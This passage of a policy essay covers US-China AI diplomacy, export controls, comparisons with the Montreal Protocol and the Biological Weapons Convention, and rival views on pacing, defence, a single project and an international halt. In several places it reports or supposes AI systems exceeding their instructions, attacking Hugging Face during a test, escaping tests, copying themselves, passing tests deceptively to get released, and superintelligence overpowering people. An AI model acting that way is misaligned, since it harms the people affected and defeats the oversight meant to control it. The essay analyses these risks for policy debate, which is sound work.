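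Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an agreement with China on safety. Bessent said in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *美财长大放厥词*.

The United States' lead over China allows more caution only if developers use the extra time for safety. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that used the country's two-year lead for safety tests would soon fall behind its domestic competitors. Without a domestic limit, export controls may only mean that the United States develops dangerous AI first. Export controls can also make a lagging state more willing to risk using an unsafe system, as Stafford and colleagues found for very hostile rivals.

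Export controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators largely agree that more restrictions will push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own chips, though he thought they were many years behind. If they succeed, the United States will lose its leverage, and inspectors will lose the easiest way to count China's chips.

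China can retaliate too. The day before Bessent's June speech, it put ten American entities on its export control list, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. In November, analysts told CNA that the new chip restrictions were among the threats to the fragile détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

So far, though, the restrictions have not stopped the two governments from talking. They agreed on new safety measures in September, when controls were already strict, and Trump and Xi met again days after the November tightening. This is evidence that export controls and modest cooperation can go together, but not that China would accept inspectors in its data centres while the United States was trying to keep chips out of them.

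### Where diplomacy stands

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. He added that the two leading AI powers needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first talks took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

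Using trade negotiators has advantages because they meet often, already know each other, and can offer something in return for a concession. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai expected their involvement to tilt the talks towards export controls and the governance of models. The risk is that safety becomes one more item to exchange for lower tariffs.

During Xi's state visit to Washington later in September, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to open a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts they published, which are nearly the same, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI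 safety* (2026).

An incident channel could be very useful in a crisis. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack and help China stop it. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government had said by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel would also help only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

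The next talks were due in November, and it isn't clear whether they took place. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods would make a common limit easier to define but would not commit either side to one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep the technology under human control. Each position suits the country that holds it, because the United States is ahead and has more to lose from a limit, while China has more to gain if the United States slows down. Xi's words are therefore weak evidence that China would accept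 a limit if it were ahead. It would be worth testing them with a specific proposal, since the United States would learn something even if China refused.

According to Bessent, the leaders did agree on one limit, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Bessent also described the new limit as a rule for "major" military operations, which would leave out many uses of autonomous drones. Neither side can easily check how the other's weapons make decisions. The rule also doesn't slow the development of stronger models.

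The United Nations is moving more slowly and has less power over the United States and China. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can give governments a shared account of the evidence, which might help them agree on how dangerous AI is. It can't make binding recommendations, and Trump's position makes a binding UN agreement unlikely for now.

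Nothing the United States and China have agreed to so far requires much restraint. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The ozone layer and biological weapons

States have agreed before to limit technologies that endangered everyone, with very different results. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and its members have since phased out nearly all of them. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

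| | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention | A limit on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of restraint** | Low, since industry could develop substitutes | Low for states with nuclear weapons | High if a lead brings wealth or power |
| **Ease of checking** | Fairly easy, because few factories made the chemicals and they show up in the air | Very hard, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory | Possible for large data centres, hard for research and copied models |
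| **Number of parties** | A few large producers at first, every country later | Nearly 190 today, though two had the largest programmes | Mainly two for now |

The United States had unusually strong reasons to limit ozone-depleting chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States had cut its use of the chemicals alone, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, so it had good reason to act whatever other countries did. An American government that believed it was in an AI race would see much less reason to accept a limit alone.

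Scientists could also detect violations without anyone's permission. In 2018, they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. An AI agreement might not survive a violation that lasted several months, whereas the ozone layer could survive one that lasted several years.

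The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries could not prove otherwise until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Negotiators later spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. AI developers would make the same objection to inspectors who wanted to examine their training methods.

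The number of parties explains little of the difference. Almost every country belongs to both treaties, and preventing the worst violation of the biological weapons ban would have required only two states. Having mainly two parties should make an AI agreement easier to negotiate, but it won't compensate for weak inspection and large sacrifices by each side. An agreement on large data centres would have a better chance than one on research, because each side could see much of what the other was doing. The Cold War agreements on nuclear missiles began this way in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers that their satellites could count and promised not to hide them.

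The Montreal Protocol also made it expensive to stay out. Members stopped trading in the restricted chemicals with non-members, and rich countries paid for poorer ones to switch to substitutes. The United States could similarly use its export controls to reward cooperation as well as punish rivalry, by selling China better chips in return for a register of all its large data centres and regular inspections. China could later leave the agreement and use the chips to race, so they would have to stay where inspectors would quickly notice a change. The offer is also losing value as China develops its own chips, and the small number of orders for the H200 suggests that an older model would not be enough.

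## Could the transition go well without coordination, or does it need more?

A US-China agreement on data centres could take years to negotiate, if it comes at all. That matters less if the AI transition can go well without one. Some people think it can, because they expect AI to spread slowly, trust customers to punish unreliable products, or believe that slowing down does more harm than good. Others would rely on better defences, or on one careful leader with no close rival. People at the other extreme think pacing and evaluators fall far short of what the danger requires, and want development to stop.

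### If AI spreads like electricity

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case against limiting AI development. They think AI may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution but expect its effects to arrive slowly. A new capability changes little until someone builds a product around it, organisations change how they work, and regulators allow its use in places like hospitals.

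Slow adoption also filters out dangerous systems. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it runs red lights and steals them. Its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the risk is zero.

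This filter doesn't stop criminals, who have no need to retrain staff or wait for a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). For misuse, they rely instead on the premise that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders have benefited most, partly because they have better access to the systems they are testing.

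Kapoor and Narayanan favor investing in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over restricting AI. Governments could pay for security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures would help even if the danger came from a foreign developer that had refused to join any agreement.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think restrictions would fail. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones, so limiting who may have powerful AI delays its spread only briefly. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to impose harsher rules to keep the same limit. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about governments bypassing ordinary lawmaking to impose them. A month after they wrote, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty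 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

Resilience is also hard to build, and some of the measures could backfire. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little to build it, because that takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Open models and more competition would make society less dependent on a few companies, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that both might make a superintelligence harder to control.

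More fundamentally, AI can be dangerous before anyone adopts it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, when the models had no customers and no hospital or bank had given them any authority. AI companies also adopt their own models faster than anyone else and use them to build the next ones.

### What Narayanan now accepts

Automated AI research is the main threat to the normal-technology view. In an interview quoted by O'Reilly Media, Narayanan said he and Kapoor did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual patterns. By July 2026 he had added a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, he defended the framework "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement makes the future unlike the past.

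Narayanan doesn't think that break is close. In September, he pointed out that AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He also noted that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He expects people to hand over every task they can specify and keep the essential but hard-to-define work in between. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that friction will prevent runaway self-improvement in AI.

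METR's November estimate weakens part of this argument. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, automating tasks has sped up progress, at least on benchmarks. The estimate does not measure whether people using the models get twice the benefit.

Narayanan also made a large concession in September, when he wrote that people can stay in control while they remain involved in enough of the research process, but that "full RSI" (full recursive self-improvement) could end their control. He considers full RSI a better target for regulation than computing power, which is close to Amodei's proposed speed limit on automated research. Keeping people involved also seems to require a common rule, because if research is faster without them, a company that keeps them involved will fall behind one that doesn't.

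The remaining disagreement is largely about timing and size. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and thinks the resulting models would overturn every calculation about what AI can't do. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides this outlook into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans, and those systems will transform the world almost at once. The first two claims are enough to make the case for limits, even for someone who doubts the third, because a developer could lose control of such a system before it had transformed anything.

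In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate the idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve, because a self-driving car, for example, has to meet unusual situations on real roads before it can learn from them. According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, the strongest evidence against this idea would be AI that quickly became good at something without much data from that field or real-world testing. Fast progress in programming can't settle the question, because a computer can run millions of programs and check the results. Fast progress in managing a factory or treating patients would be much stronger evidence against Narayanan's view.

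### What customers can and can't punish

A simpler argument against coordination is that unsafe AI sells badly. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits, but it remains in the business.

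Four companies are a small sample, and the market didn't produce this result alone. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of Cruise's decline to the loss of its licence, and licensing is a guardrail. They also list industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where companies neglected safety until regulation made them bear the consequences. They accept that customers aren't always enough and that regulation should fill the gaps.

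Social media is their example of a market that failed. After a car crash, people usually know which company made the car. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm harmed a teenager or a democracy, so the company that runs it loses few customers.

Rare catastrophes are harder still for customers to punish, because most careless companies will not have had one. If an AI agent wrongly deletes files in one job out of a thousand, a business that gives it 500 jobs a day will notice within the week. But if a careless developer runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year and a careful one runs 0.1 percent, the careless developer has a 90 percent chance of a clean record after ten years, compared with 99 percent for the careful one. Customers who looked at past performance would usually see no difference between them.

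The commercial argument therefore works only for catastrophes that give customers plenty of warning. It would gain support if the faults that annoy customers, such as agents exceeding their instructions, were early versions of the faults that could kill people. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, may be one such case. The argument would fail if a model with a hidden dangerous goal could still be pleasant and reliable at work, because customers would then reward a dangerous product.

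### The case for going faster

Accelerationists object to slowing down even if everyone does it together. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI at all will cause deaths, and compared blocking an AI that could have saved people to murder. Earlier that year, he had argued that AI won't decide to kill anyone because it isn't alive and doesn't want anything.

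That second argument misses the concern. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a system can do great harm without being conscious or hostile. It can cause a disaster by pursuing a badly specified objective, or because someone uses it as a weapon.

Andreessen's first argument, about the harm of delay, succeeds only if a year of safety work would lower the risk by less than the roughly 1 percent lost to a year's delay. That could be true if the danger is tiny or if safety research doesn't work. Andreessen's supporters would have to give up the argument if the danger had been substantial to begin with and research during a pause clearly made models safer.

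The economist Tyler Cowen argued more cautiously, in a 2023 essay on existential risk, that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a technology as important as AI, just as nobody could foresee what the printing press would do. He was therefore suspicious of anyone who stressed a single outcome, such as extinction, and thought societies should go ahead with AI.

But if nobody can predict the effects of AI, nobody can know that going faster is safe either. Uncertainty usually favours choices that people can reverse. Governments can end a six-month delay, but they may not be able to recall a model that has copied itself around the world. Cowen's supporters can answer that restrictions are hard to reverse too. The usual example is nuclear power, which public opposition and regulation held back for decades in many countries.

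Nuclear power also shows why an accelerationist might want more care. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the backlash came because people near the plants felt the effects of poor safety. A serious AI accident could likewise lead to harsher and longer-lasting rules than a planned slowdown would. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up this idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Whether an accelerationist should support pacing then depends on how likely an accident is without it and how strongly the public would react.

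### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees with accelerationists that technology has mostly improved people's lives, but he doesn't want to speed up everything. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed putting money and talent into technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His examples include air filters and faster vaccines against pandemics, and software mathematically proven to be secure. He calls this approach d/acc, for defensive acceleration.

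One country can start building defences without waiting for the others, which is an advantage over a treaty. But a company that pays for clean air in its offices gets only part of the benefit, since its employees also infect fewer people elsewhere. Private buyers will therefore spend too little, and governments would have to subsidise the rest.

Defensive technology can replace limits on AI only if the defences are ready before attackers have the capability. Suppose a new closed model can break the encryption that hospitals use, open models catch up in four months, and hospitals need twelve months to replace the encryption. Attackers would then have the advantage for eight months. Installing the new encryption faster would close the gap, but so would slower progress in frontier AI or tighter control of the model.

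Something like this may already have begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that US security agencies and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, have urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. Their statements followed recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz adds that some of AI's unexpected new abilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies with closed models didn't have a large lead. If he is right, defenders have time partly because only a few companies have the strongest models, a situation Kapoor and Narayanan think can't last.

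Defences also work better against misuse than against loss of control. An air filter stops a virus whoever made it, but a superintelligence could look for a method that nobody had prepared for. Even Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive technology, takes this possibility seriously. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he supported liability for AI users and developers and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week.

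### A long lead

Coordination would be less important if one developer or country were far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a large lead over China and use part of it for safety when AI begins to automate AI research. He expected the government to take charge of advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028.

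The value of a lead depends on its length and on what the leader does with it. In Gan's scenario, a three-month lead spent on all-out safety research would cut the hazard by about half, and a six-month lead by about three-quarters. If the research were only a quarter as productive, the six-month lead would cut the hazard by only about 30 percent.

American developers are too close together for any of them to have much of a lead to give up. A leader also loses its advantage if someone steals its model weights. Even a developer with a long, secure lead might not give any of it up. Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that Trump used his slogan about winning AI at the United Nations in September. A government that thinks this way has a strong reason to widen its lead and little reason to reduce it.

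Aschenbrenner's plan would look much more credible if a leading developer had ever announced that it would use most of its lead for safety work and then done so. Anthropic's six-week training delay is the closest example so far, but it covers only one stage of training.

### A single project

A government could create a lead by merging its developers into one project. In Gan's race model, a lone developer would accept delay as readily as developers under a common rule, because it has nobody to race. But an American project would probably still have a Chinese rival, and the benefit two racing developers require before accepting a month of delay is about 60 percent of what three require. Merging the American companies would therefore leave most of the pressure to race in place.

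A centralised project could also improve security. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites RAND research indicating that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined foreign states without government help. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise development, but she warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

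Her safeguards show how much a single project would still need guardrails:

- A board of technical experts would have legal power from Congress to stop the training of a new model.
- Both senior leaders and technical staff could start an emergency pause.
- Staff could raise safety concerns through a protected channel that has to resolve them.
- A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

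Hastings-Woodhouse also wants leaders to stay willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly. That may be the hardest condition to meet, since the usual reason for starting such a project is to build AGI first.

The main objection to a single project is the power it gives to whoever controls it. Suppose a race between companies carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and a single project lowers this to 10 percent. The project also adds a chance that its leaders use it to seize lasting power. If a seizure would be as bad as the catastrophe, the project is the better choice only if that added chance is below about 11 percent. If it would be half as bad, the limit is about 22 percent. Nobody can estimate these chances well, and they would depend on courts, elections and the loyalty of soldiers as much as on AI.

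A joint limit on several developers avoids some of this danger, because no one organisation ends up with all the most powerful models, but it needs more verification. People who trust their own government more than they trust rival companies to keep a bargain will tend to prefer the project, though Americans and Chinese are unlikely to agree on which government should run it.

### The case for a halt

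In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that no guardrail makes superintelligence safe with present methods. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Developers don't write a model's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the model behaves well in training, and nobody can read from those numbers what it is aiming at.
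2. A system trained this way will end up wanting things its makers didn't intend. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, and people then invented sweeteners that provide none.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would use the world's resources to pursue them, and people would lose any contest with it.
4. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower them. The first system that can do so is a new situation, and a failure there leaves nobody to try again.

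If this is right, pacing only delays the disaster, and tests don't help much because a capable system will pass them if its goal is to be released. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban backed by the threat of force, with the very low limits on chips and training runs in their institute's draft treaty. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a less detailed statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. More than 100,000 people signed it.

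Amodei disputes the second and third steps. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that pessimists assume an AI will pursue one narrow goal, while real models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would still take the resources people need unless one of those things was human welfare in a form people would recognise.

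Amodei and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different systems. Amodei describes the models researchers can study, and Yudkowsky describes a much stronger one that pursues its goals as effectively as possible. They mainly disagree about whether further training turns the first kind into the second. Today's models provide only weak evidence on this, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect weak models to look manageable.

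Amodei also says that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Careful work prevents some failures, such as the shared message board that OpenAI overlooked. But it can't make up for a scientific method that no one has discovered yet, just as good hygiene couldn't cure infections before antibiotics.

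The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport rejects an earlier premise of the argument. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. METR's findings make his view harder to believe, since models now do a good deal of the research on their successors. Even if Newport is right, he has not shown that a ban on superintelligence would be harmful. A ban on something impossible would do harm mainly by stopping useful work that looked similar.

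Sienicki and Sienicki offer a better way to test the argument. They separate the steps from a first failure to extinction. The harm has to spread widely, people have to fail to stop it, and survivors have to be unable to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. If there were five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole chain would be about 33 percent, far below the certainty in the book's title.

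This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would certainly die, but it offers little reassurance, since few people would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. The later steps also aren't independent, because an AI able to defeat every attempt to stop it could probably prevent recovery too. And people could permanently lose control of their future without dying, which requires fewer steps.

A different reply is that nobody could enforce a halt for long as training gets cheaper. A ban that only careful countries obeyed could leave the most advanced AI development to secret projects. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a ban could be necessary even if it is hard to enforce, and that governments would enforce it if they believed their own survival depended on it. Yudkowsky and Soares would still need to persuade the American and Chinese governments, neither of which has accepted even a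 modest limit on the speed of AI development.

Some people who fear an imminent disaster have given up on policy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, call this premature. In November, California proposed independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdowns. These measures fall far short of a worldwide halt, but a state with the legal power to shut down a dangerous system could do so while governments negotiated broader measures. Steps towards pacing could therefore help the campaign for a halt, unless they persuade the public that the problem is under control.

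Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong if researchers could reliably identify a model's goals and use that knowledge to predict what much stronger models will do. If two years of well-funded research made no progress towards this, supporters of pacing would be wrong and a halt would be the only safe course, although it would be no easier to negotiate.

The table shows which of the three remedies each position calls for, and the main fact about the world on which it depends.

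| Position | Aligned incentives | Collective action | Guardrails | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as normal technology | Yes, through ordinary liability and regulation | Little, unless full recursive self-improvement is near | Mainly on how people use AI | Adoption stays slow and defenders keep up with attackers |
| Customers reward safety | Mostly in place already | No | Few | Dangerous faults show up early as faults that customers notice |
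| Acceleration | Existing ones are enough | No | As few as possible | Delay lowers the danger by less than it costs |
| Defensive technology | Yes, with subsidies for defence | Some, to pay for shared protection | In reserve, including a cut in computing power | Defences are ready before attackers catch up |
| One leader with a long lead | Yes, so that the leader spends its lead | Not with rivals | Inside the leading developer | The lead is long and secure, and the leader uses it for safety |
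| A single public project | Less important without domestic rivals | Central control replaces it at home | Yes, on the project and its leaders | The project stays accountable and foreign rivals stay behind |
| An international halt | Not enough | Yes, worldwide | Yes, a ban | Present methods can't control superintelligence, and governments can enforce a ban |
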